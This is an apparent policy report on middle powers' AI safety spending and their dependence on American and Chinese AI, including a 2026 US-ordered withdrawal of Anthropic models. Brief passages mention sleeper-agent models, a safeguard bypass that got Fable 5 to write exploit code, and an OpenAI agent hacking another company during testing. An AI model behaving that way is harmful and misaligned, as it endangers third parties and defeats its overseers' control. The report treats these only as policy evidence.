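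The fund's terms are a clearer sign of priorities than its size. The fund now pays up to 80 per cent of a company's costs if the provider is Canadian-owned, and up to 50 per cent otherwise. At these maximum rates, the government pays an extra C$300,000 on a C$1 million bill to favour a Canadian-owned provider, money that could have gone to another company.

The largest Canadian promise, the C$15 billion in data-centre financing, was supposed to generate C$45 billion in projects but never launched. The Logic reported that the next budget didn't revive it, even though the same party was still in power.

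### Safety's share of AI funding

Dividing a government's AI safety funding by all its public AI funding gives a rough idea of how it balances safety against promoting the technology. Canada's 2024 package is a good example because the government listed every item:

- C$2 billion for computing
- C$200 million for regional businesses
- C$100 million for smaller companies' AI projects
- C$50 million for retraining workers
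- C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute
- C$5.1 million to enforce a proposed AI law

These amounts add up to C$2,405.1 million. The safety institute's share is 2.1 per cent, so the commonly reported 2 per cent is right. Including the enforcement money raises the share to 2.3 per cent.

For 2026, safety's share of the total depends on what counts as safety and whether the total includes the government's stake in the model developer Cohere. The table uses Gowling WLG's amounts plus the C$50 million that the government promised the safety institute in its June strategy. The total is about C$3.0 billion without the Cohere stake and C$4.6 billion with it. The amounts cover different periods, so the percentages are approximate.

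| What counts as safety, Canada 2026 | Amount (C$ million) | Share without Cohere | Share with Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | 50 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Institute and LawZero | 200 | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Institute, LawZero, digital regulator and Global Partnership on AI | 382.5 | 12.6% | 8.3% |

Canada's share has fallen slightly since 2024 on the narrowest count, but it has at least doubled if LawZero is included. Any single percentage for Canada in 2026 therefore depends mostly on the definition used.

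The AI Security Institute's £240 million was 12 per cent of the British government's £2 billion AI plan of 2025, about six times Canada's share in 2024. If the £750 million for Edinburgh is on top of that plan, the British share is just under 9 per cent.

Much of the difference between the two countries comes from computing, which made up 83 per cent of Canada's package. Without computing, the safety institute's C$50 million would be 12 per cent of the package. If Canada had included its C$15 billion data centre financing scheme in the 2024 package, the institute's share would have been 0.3 per cent, and cancelling the scheme would have raised the share sevenfold without changing the institute's funding.

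The right share is also unclear. Testing a frontier model costs about the same whether a country spends C$1 billion or C$10 billion on computing, so there is no obvious reason for a testing budget to grow in proportion to the rest. The share is most useful for tracking one government over time, if the definitions stay the same and computing is shown separately.

### Why a safety budget might be low

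A government may spend little on AI safety because it doesn't take the risks seriously. Internal papers would be good evidence of this if they showed that ministers rejected officials' proposals for safety work for reasons other than cost. If the government also neither follows other countries' findings nor has a plan for a serious AI incident, neglect is the most likely explanation.

A low total can also reflect deliberate specialisation. A small country might work only on how models behave in its own languages and rely on an ally to test for biological or cyber risks. Evidence of this would be a written division of labour, adequate funding for the chosen subject, and partners who use the results. Canada's agreement to exchange information with Britain is consistent with specialisation, but it doesn't show that the two countries have divided up the work.

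Some governments may be free riding, which means benefiting from work that others pay for. Once researchers publish a way to make models safer, every country can use it without leaving less for the others. Suppose a finding would cost $10 million and be worth $4 million to each of five countries. No country would pay for it alone, but if all five split the cost, each pays $2 million and comes out $2 million ahead. If one refuses, the other four can pay $2.5 million each and still come out $1.5 million ahead, while the country that refused gains the full $4 million. Every government therefore has a reason to refuse, and if they all do, nobody does the research.

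This changes if one country values the finding at more than $10 million, because it would then pay for the work even if nobody else did. Britain's safety institute has about nine times the budget of the American one, even though the United States has by far the largest AI industry and so would seem to have the most reason to pay. Simple self-interest therefore doesn't explain the pattern well, unless American officials are relying on Britain or on the companies' own research.

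A country can free ride only to a point, because institutes elsewhere may have to keep some test results confidential, especially for unreleased models, and its government needs its own experts to judge and apply what they publish. Showing that a country was free riding would require evidence that it relied on foreign findings, could afford to contribute, and chose not to because others were already paying.

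A government's response when an ally cuts its safety budget can help distinguish the three explanations. A free rider would have a reason to start paying, a specialist would look for a new partner or widen its own work, and a government that didn't care would probably do nothing. Canada's C$150 million for LawZero is evidence against both neglect and free riding, provided the government pays it and LawZero shares its results.

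### Laws, expertise and access

Some of what a government does about AI safety costs little. It can require companies to test their models, hire a few experts on those models, or persuade developers to give it early access to new ones. If these measures matter most, a table of budgets mainly measures the least important part of the government's effort.

Legal powers are the clearest example of a priority that spending doesn't measure. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers of general-purpose models to have them evaluated, and almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find. With twice the budget, most of these bodies might find more dangerous behaviour, but they still couldn't order a company to fix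 it. Kenya and Nigeria would hardly stand out in a spending table, yet they are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the group.

A draft law, like a funding announcement, can commit a government to little. Canada introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 and in 2024 promised C$5.1 million for enforcement, but Parliament never passed the act. Gowling WLG notes that the 2026 budget doesn't propose a successor.

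Laws that do pass need people to enforce them. Canada's planned regulator for online safety and privacy would eventually cost C$29.3 million a year, nearly three times the C$10 million a year that the 2024 budget gave the safety institute. Expert staff need competitive salaries, and early access to a model is of little use without engineers and computers to test it. A budget close to zero is therefore quite informative, because it rules out serious testing and enforcement, but the difference between two well-funded institutes is much weaker evidence of which government takes safety more seriously.

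## What dependence on foreign AI means and what harm it could do

People who criticise a small AI budget usually object to more than the priorities behind it. They warn that the country will end up relying on AI systems that foreigners control. Their full argument has four premises:

1. Access to capable AI is becoming essential to a country's prosperity and security.
2. The United States and China supply nearly all of it.
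3. The suppliers or their governments can withdraw that supply, ration it, raise its price or shape what it does.
4. Public money on a scale that a middle power can afford would reduce the exposure.

The conclusion that underfunding AI keeps a country exposed depends on all four premises being true. If affordable sums made no difference, for example, a government that spent generously would be just as exposed as one that didn't, though the danger could still be real. There is good evidence about who supplies AI and what governments can do to that supply, but much less about how badly a country would suffer without it.

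### Importing and dependence

Middle powers import AI as they import oil or aircraft. They become dependent on a supplier when replacing it would be slow and expensive.

Suppose two countries each spend $1 billion a year on foreign AI and would each lose $5 million for every week without it. The first has kept its software easy to connect to other models. It could switch suppliers in two weeks for $20 million, so a cut-off would cost it $30 million in total. The second has built its tax and benefits systems around one company's product and would need 18 months and $400 million to switch. A cut-off would cost it about $790 million, even though both countries spend the same amount on foreign AI.

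Switching away from a foreign AI platform tends to get harder the more a country uses it. Brookings expects the difficulty to grow as these platforms spread from offices to factories and infrastructure. Data builds up in the supplier's systems, staff learn skills that only work on one platform, and ministers become reluctant to disrupt services that people rely on.

The terms on which a country gets foreign AI also matter. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes "maker" from "taker" dependence. A maker negotiates joint development or technology transfer, as India does in its semiconductor strategy. A taker adopts a finished system that it can barely modify or audit.

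### What a country can depend on

A country can depend on foreign chips, cloud services, models, or judgements about whether a model is safe. Losing access would have different effects in each case.

| Dependence on | If the supply stops | How soon it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Existing machines keep running, but the country can't replace them or add more | Months or years |
| Cloud services | Applications stop, and users may lose access to their data | Hours or days |
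| Models that the developer runs | Anything built on the model stops or has to use another one | Minutes or hours |
| Foreign safety judgements | The country loses a model it considers safe, or uses one it would have rejected | When the judgement changes |

Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, according to Song and colleagues, so even a domestic model usually needs foreign hardware. Japan's government-backed Noetra project, which develops models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings notes that this leaves the project exposed to American jurisdiction, even if the model itself is Japanese.

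For cloud services, who owns the provider matters more than where the data centre is. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies headquartered in the United States, even if the data is stored abroad. A Canadian government white paper from November 2025, cited by Chatham House, describes such foreign legal claims as a risk to Canada's control of its data. China also requires companies that store data there to give the state access. A "sovereign" cloud run by a foreign company may therefore offer less control than its name suggests, and Song and colleagues warn that such products can deepen dependence.

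Most users reach frontier models over the internet, while the models stay on the developers' machines. A developer can change its model or switch it off at any time, and users can't fully inspect it. Song and colleagues mention the risk of "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

Dependence on foreign safety judgements is the easiest kind to overlook. A government with no experts of its own has to trust the developer or the developer's government. Even having experts doesn't give it a veto. The UK AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June 2026, but the US government decided that the model was too dangerous for foreigners to use, and later reversed that decision. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes from the episode that governments, rather than companies, will now make such decisions.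 Most countries would then depend on a foreign government's decisions.

### The case for concern

Brookings's main concern is that dependence could turn into what it calls subordination, where a country keeps its formal sovereignty but loses practical control of the systems that its defence, health service and industry rely on. The mere possibility that the supplier's government would cut off access could make ministers more cautious about trade or foreign policy.

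As evidence, Brookings cites a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. It concerns Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Under the draft, signing is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint project among middle powers. Reuters couldn't establish whether the letter would be sent, so the draft is weak evidence of policy, but it shows that officials had considered such a condition.

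Chatham House treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable and worries about how countries manage it. A country that aligns with one superpower risks losing its supply if that superpower becomes unwilling or unable to provide it. The country may also have to adopt its partner's standards, and it may lose access to the rival's technology. Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", in which a government puts the terms in writing, monitors the risks and keeps alternatives open.

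The Tony Blair Institute, by contrast, is mainly concerned that countries will fail to access and apply the best AI. In his foreword, Blair calls this one of the greatest threats to sovereignty today, because countries that can't use the best AI will come to depend on those that can. Song and colleagues say that relying on foreign providers is "not inherently negative" and is often the fastest and cheapest way to get frontier capabilities.

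None of the three recommends self-sufficiency. The Blair Institute's version fits the underfunding argument least well, because a government that accepted it might reasonably respond by buying more American AI.

### Does a country need the best AI?

The argument's first premise is that countries need "capable" AI, but people who worry about foreign control usually assume that countries need the best AI. If last year's models are good enough, a country has many more suppliers to choose from.

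Leicht, who writes on AI strategy for middle powers, argues that small differences in AI capability will matter. Companies with weaker AI could lose to foreign rivals, much as a trading firm loses money if its orders arrive microseconds late. AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings could overwhelm government offices. Attackers could use near-leading models against countries that defend themselves with worse ones. Leicht acknowledges that this is uncertain. High-frequency trading is an extreme example, since most businesses have much more room for error.

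The evidence is strongest for cyber security. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.

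But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and out-of-date software, which a country can fix without a frontier model. Few hospitals, power grids or armed forces need frontier AI to function yet, so losing it today would be costly for some companies and an inconvenience for most public services. The first premise is therefore mainly a forecast. It could come true quickly, and new capacity takes years to build, so a government can't wait to see whether it does.

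### How concentrated is the supply?

Song and colleagues estimate that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent. South Korea's science ministry cites figures for 2025 that put the number of notable AI models at 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. The second premise is therefore largely right, although South Korea's eight models show that middle powers can build respectable ones.

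How much the concentration matters depends on the threat. Several American companies compete to sell frontier models, so a customer facing a price rise from one can switch to another. But these companies are all subject to US law, so switching between them doesn't help if the US government restricts them all.

### Restrictions in 2025 and 2026

#### Chips

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to advanced chips, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and all other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import. India, Singapore and Malaysia were among the countries facing caps, according to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025). The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations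 took effect.

Also in 2025, the United States began to require a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the decision. Neither case deprived a middle power of chips, but the tier rule shows that friendly countries can face limits too.

#### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case involves two models that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cyber security. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to stop all access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

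According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but unclear, because American export law hasn't traditionally covered foreigners who use software over the internet.

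The two sides disagree about the cause of the suspension. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. The company, which had an obvious interest in the result, later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The government's letter isn't public, so outsiders can't settle the question.

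On 26 June, the government allowed "certain trusted partners" to have access to Mythos 5 but kept Fable 5 blocked, according to Fortune (2026). American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The company was still discussing access to Mythos for its international partners.

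Fable 5 also came back slightly changed, with a new filter that Anthropic had worked on with the US government. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Foreign customers had to accept this change without a say in it.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning or any contractual remedy, and that some companies had to stop in the middle of tasks. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. But the models had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers could go back to the ones they had used the week before. The episode is strong evidence that a government can withdraw a model within hours, but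 little evidence of how much damage this would do to a country that had spent years building on it.

#### Rationing and prices

Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. When Anthropic released the next versions of its two models in September, it again kept the less restricted one, Mythos 5.1, for vetted partners in fields such as cyber security and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The stated reason for these limits is safety, and they don't single out foreigners, but in practice American companies and officials decide which foreign hospitals or banks count as trustworthy.

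Tech Policy Press describes the result as a de facto licensing regime. It could become more formal. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for the government to review frontier models before release. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, after an OpenAI agent hacked another company during testing.

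There is much less evidence of price rises. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens, 20 per cent less than for the previous version. Suppliers might still raise prices later, once customers find it hard to leave.

The third premise is therefore well supported for withdrawal and rationing, and partly for shaping. For pricing it is mostly conjecture.

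### Would suppliers really cut off their customers?

Countries routinely import essential goods, and most of that trade is safe because both sides benefit. Leicht, who takes the risk seriously, calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for years. The June episode partly supports this. The ban lasted less than three weeks, and Rozenshtein noted at the time that the US government wanted a quick solution because a long ban could damage confidence in American AI. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that the ban still drove European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers.

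But a supplier's need for customers protects those customers only if the supplier decides whether to keep selling. Anthropic wanted to keep selling, and the government overruled it. Officials who see a threat to national security may accept commercial losses, especially if the company losing money is one they are already in dispute with.

A country can stockpile oil and medicines, but it can't stockpile future use of an AI model that runs on someone else's computers. Leicht therefore worries about shortages as well as cut-offs. Suppliers short of computing power might prioritize domestic customers or their own training runs, and customers abroad would struggle to prove that the shortage was avoidable.

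A supplier's government can also gain influence without cutting off supply. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a strategy in which great powers attach conditions to export approvals to tie other countries to them. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted export controls and limits on working with China in return for American compute, according to Song and colleagues. That may have been a good deal for the Emirates. For most middle powers, a gradual loss of choice seems a more likely harm than a sudden cutoff.

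Middle powers have some leverage. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge points out that the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce advanced AI chips. South Korea is a leading maker of the memory those chips use. But if the Netherlands stopped exporting machines, existing American data centres would keep running, whereas the United States can switch off a model in an afternoon. American export rules also cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, so the Netherlands doesn't fully control ASML's exports.

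Satellite navigation is a useful precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China pay for their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The Europeans did so despite their close alliance with Washington. Their decision shows that they thought protection against a cut-off was worth paying for, but not that a cut-off was likely.

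### Open-weight models as a fallback

The best objection to the third premise is that a country can keep using an open-weight model it has already downloaded, even if the developer shuts down or its government bans further exports. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models significantly better than relying on closed ones, but still a form of dependence.

Controls on software also have a poor record. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source code, and most of the restrictions were gone by 2000. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading either. Chips are harder to copy than code, but Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds that a growing grey market and more efficient algorithms have already weakened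 chip controls. Even a control that fails over a decade can disrupt a hospital for weeks. Controls may also hurt allies more than adversaries, because allies are more likely to comply.

How much protection an open model offers depends on how far it lags behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, the British and American government testers published a joint assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

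| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Took full control in exploit tasks, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole attack, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. Ten attempts is also a small sample. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The weaker model is therefore a decent substitute when failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker. On the exploit tasks it failed every time, and there is no sign that more attempts would have helped.

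These tests cover only cyber security. Leicht puts open models in general about a generation behind the frontier. That gap probably matters little for translating documents or sorting benefit claims, and a country that lost access to closed models could carry on with such work. The gap could matter a great deal for finding weaknesses in the country's power grid before an attacker does.

Falling back on open-weight models also leaves a country dependent on foreign decisions. Leicht warns, as do Woodward and Rogoyski, that Chinese developers or their government might stop releasing these models. Copies a country had already downloaded would keep working but would fall further behind newer models each year.

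Running a large open model also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each took up only half a byte, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a single AI chip has. Serving a whole country would take many copies. A government with no data centres of its own would have to rent that capacity, most likely from an American cloud company.

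## Whether more public money reduces dependence

Most new public projects in sovereign AI pay for computers, which open-weight models need to run. The fourth premise of the underfunding argument is that this kind of spending, at a scale a middle power can afford, reduces a country's exposure to foreign suppliers. The premise fails if the money buys things that don't reduce that exposure, or if the things that would reduce it cost too much.

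### What the programmes have built

CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), an August update to its index of government-backed projects, counts 184 projects in 67 countries. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026. Infrastructure made up 80 per cent of the new projects, up from 62 per cent in the previous six months, and only 5 per cent involved national datasets. Two fifths of the countries back just one project. India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan are among the few places with working programmes in all three of compute, models and data.

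Most governments that want a national model fine-tune someone else's open-weight model, training it further on local data at a fraction of the cost of a new one. CNAS found 25 model projects that disclose their base model, and 14 of them use Meta's Llama. Three fifths of the foreign base models are American. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

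The American share of base models probably overstates how exposed these projects are, since a ministry that has already downloaded Llama would lose access only to future versions.

Another 21 projects train a model from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. About two thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, at least 40 times as many. Size doesn't measure quality, but CNAS judges that all the models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier.

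Foreign companies also help build most of the projects. More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company, so American companies take part in about half of all these projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026. Either governments are relying more on domestic firms, or less is public about the suppliers of newer projects.

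### From foreign clouds to foreign chips

CNAS argues that a national data centre leaves a country dependent on American technology and "only shifts exposure" from cloud services to chips. Nvidia alone supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index, and its main rivals there, AMD, Intel and Cerebras, are also American. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticised Britain in 2025 for lacking its own AI infrastructure, *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) called the remark "somewhat self-serving", because Britain would fill the gap largely with Nvidia's chips. At Davos in January 2026, Huang advised every country to build its own AI infrastructure, according to *Davos 2026* (Computer Weekly, 2026).

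The shift can still be worth paying for, because a chip that a country already owns keeps working after its supplier stops selling. A health service that rents computing from an American cloud company could lose its systems the same day if the US government ordered the company to stop serving it. If the health service's own government instead owned a data centre with 5,000 Nvidia chips and ran an open-weight model on them, a ban on chip exports would not interrupt the service at first. If 5 per cent of the remaining chips failed each year and none were replaced, about 4,750 would still work after one year and 3,870 after five. The health service would have to use ageing equipment, but it would have years to find another supplier.

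That benefit depends on who runs the data centre and what runs on it. The Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia's interests* reports that almost all of Australia's data-centre infrastructure hosts foreign-owned capacity for inference (running models that are already trained). A government that owns its machines still gains little if they run a closed model that the developer can withdraw.

Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign AI cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, but its operator, Oracle, is an American company subject to US law. A government could spend far less on a smaller facility that it ran itself and be better protected against an American order.

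### Four national programmes

#### Switzerland's Apertus

Swiss public researchers trained Apertus from scratch on a national supercomputer that uses Nvidia chips. The supercomputer also serves many other research projects, so the model's cost depends on how much of the computer's price one assigns to the model. Apertus performs worse than frontier models, but the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the resulting system does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

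The Ticino system is good evidence that a weaker model can be enough for a particular public service, but it does little to show that Switzerland needed to train its own. Llama Scout is an open-weight model, so the canton could have run it on local machines and kept its documents just as private. Llama Scout might also have translated better than the Swiss model after the same fine-tuning. By training its own model, Switzerland mainly gains the ability to build the next version without waiting for Meta to release one. That ability would become valuable if foreign developers stopped publishing their models.

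#### India's Sarvam

Sarvam's models handle text, speech and images and are meant to support all 22 of India's national languages. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, reports that schools and health services already use them. Rural patients can use WhatsApp to ask for medical advice or book an appointment.

The government supports such developers mainly by subsidising computing. Its IndiaAI Mission had a pool of 38,000 graphics chips in early 2026, all from American suppliers. At $30,000 each, that many chips would cost over $1.1 billion, but India pays only part of this because it mostly subsidises access to them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says much of India's model development relies on American cloud companies. WhatsApp is also American. India has therefore gained control over the model and the data but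 still depends on foreign companies for chips, cloud services and the messaging app.

For many Indian users, the main gain may be a model that works in smaller Indian languages, which foreign models handle badly. Such a model would be useful even if no foreign supplier ever threatened to withdraw.

India is also looking for foreign money. In February 2026, the Emirati technology group G42 agreed to set up a large supercomputer in India with Cerebras hardware. The project is funded by Emirati capital and governed by Indian rules, which require the data to stay in the country. Joshi presents the deal as an example of "managed interdependence", in which a country builds what it can and spreads its remaining dependence over several partners. The deal gives India an alternative to Nvidia, but the chips are still American, and India now also depends on an Emirati company that reportedly plans to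 own and operate such facilities for several governments.

#### South Korea's national programme

South Korea's science ministry funds several kinds of support for Korean models through its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project. The CNAS index describes one of these models, A.X K1 from the consortium led by SK Telecom, in unusual technical detail. The government gave grants through two agencies, but SK Telecom bought the chips itself, so public money, in an undisclosed amount, covered only part of the cost.

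The training run used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, or roughly 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $5 million to $8 million. This excludes salaries, data, experiments and failed runs, which could easily cost more than the run.

A rough calculation shows how far such a run is from the frontier. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for any one token, and the developers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens:

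6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ operations that California's law sets as its threshold for frontier models. The Korean consortium would have needed about ten years on the same machines to reach it.

Anyone may download A.X K1 and use it commercially, so no foreign government can take it away from Korean users. The consortium includes Rebellions, a Korean designer of AI chips, whose products might one day reduce the need for Nvidia's. CNAS lists the model as operational, which means that people can use it, but this status doesn't show how many Korean companies or ministries have replaced a foreign model with it.

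#### Canada's stake in Cohere

Canada has chosen to buy a stake in Cohere by investing up to C$1.6 billion in a planned C$7 billion funding round, which would value the company at nearly C$36 billion, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. At that valuation, the full amount would buy about 4.5 per cent of the company. The German retail group Schwarz leads the round, and Nvidia is also investing.

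A holding of that size wouldn't normally give the government control, so the conditions matter more. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that Cohere must keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and put at least C$1.7 billion into computing infrastructure by 2030. The government will pay in stages. The jobs requirement does almost nothing to reduce exposure. The headquarters and incorporation requirement does the most, because it makes it harder for a foreign buyer to move the company under another country's law.

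The Canadian government had earlier promised Cohere, a Canadian developer, up to C$240 million towards a C$725 million computing project. According to the government's *Strategic Response Fund* statement, Cohere will be the anchor tenant of a new facility in Ontario, in partnership with the American cloud company CoreWeave. BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre* reports that Cohere's chief executive said the facility would use Nvidia chips. The subsidy therefore also pays two American suppliers, one of which owns shares in Cohere.

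Gowling WLG notes that Cohere's AI is being introduced across the federal public service, and Cohere (2026) claims 300 customers worldwide, 20 times as many as a year before. That would mean it had only about 15 customers the previous year, so the company may be counting customers for only some of its products. Neither source shows how many customers could do without American models because they use Cohere.

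Reactions in Canada have been mixed. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* mentions experts who object to the secret terms and to the government picking winners. A stake also gives ministers a reason to favour Cohere when they buy software, even if a rival product is better.

### What four strategies would fund

#### A national stack

Supporters of a national stack want their country to have its own compute and its own model, even if the model isn't the best. *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that once AI runs the machinery of the state, "a foreign off-switch becomes a vulnerability". It proposes that Australia treat computing power as critical infrastructure, require foreign companies to reserve part of their local data centres for Australian use,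 and build a model that Australians own and run.

Only the last of these proposals needs much public money. Reserving capacity is a legal condition, and the companies bear most of the cost, although they may ask for something in return or build elsewhere.

The usual objection is cost. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI. Here’s why* cites a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. It adds that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a budget that paid for a frontier model today would cover between 1/16 and 1/150 of the cost of one four years from now.

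This objection is decisive against a national frontier model, but it doesn't apply to the more modest proposal of building models that follow some way behind the frontier. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) makes a better argument against that proposal. If the United States withholds its best models and they turn out to be essential, having weaker models won't help. If it keeps selling them, a country does better to import them.

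That leaves out a temporary cut-off, like the one in June 2026, when a weaker domestic model could keep services running for a few weeks. It also leaves out work that doesn't need a frontier model, where Leicht accepts that follower models are useful. Elsewhere, he suggests that European allies could keep a company such as Mistral as a shared fallback. What remains of his argument is a political warning that ministers who have spent hundreds of millions on a national champion may be slow to admit that it has fallen behind, and may push public bodies and companies to use it anyway.

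A government that wants a modest national stack should therefore plan for a recurring budget, probably in the hundreds of millions or low billions of dollars. It should also compare each new model with the best open-weight model it could download for free.

#### One part of the supply chain

Chatham House suggests that countries with industrial strengths should become indispensable in one segment of the AI supply chain, so that others depend on them in return. The standard example is ASML, which has no competitor for its most advanced machines. Governments would audit their supply chains, concentrate investment on one or two areas, and then offer what their countries make in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute.

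They would also need to stop foreign companies from buying the most promising firms. Chatham House calls Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain. But DeepMind has since had Google's money and computers, and it might have achieved much less had it stayed independent. Reviewing takeovers costs the treasury little, though it can put off the investors young companies need.

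It is hard to know what to specialise in. Chatham House calls it an open question which companies will hold such positions in the 2030s. TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most advanced chips, was founded in 1987, and no government can buy a position like that in one budget. Specialisation suits countries that already have a strength to build on, such as South Korea with its memory chips, although the leverage it gives works slowly.

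#### Pooling money across countries

Countries have more to gain from sharing the cost of training an AI model than the cost of running it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book, which costs the same however many people read it, and running the model to printing copies. If ten countries split a training cost of $3 billion equally, each would pay $300 million and could then run the model on its own machines under its own laws.

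The essay cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as evidence that countries can share large technical projects. It also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who grew up in Europe or India and now work in California, so a joint project would have to persuade many of them to leave.

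Leicht's estimate for a joint frontier project is far higher, at about $500 billion over four years. He offers it as an informed guess and says that his compute numbers could be well off. His main items add up as follows:

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other political support | 80 |
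| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computers until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

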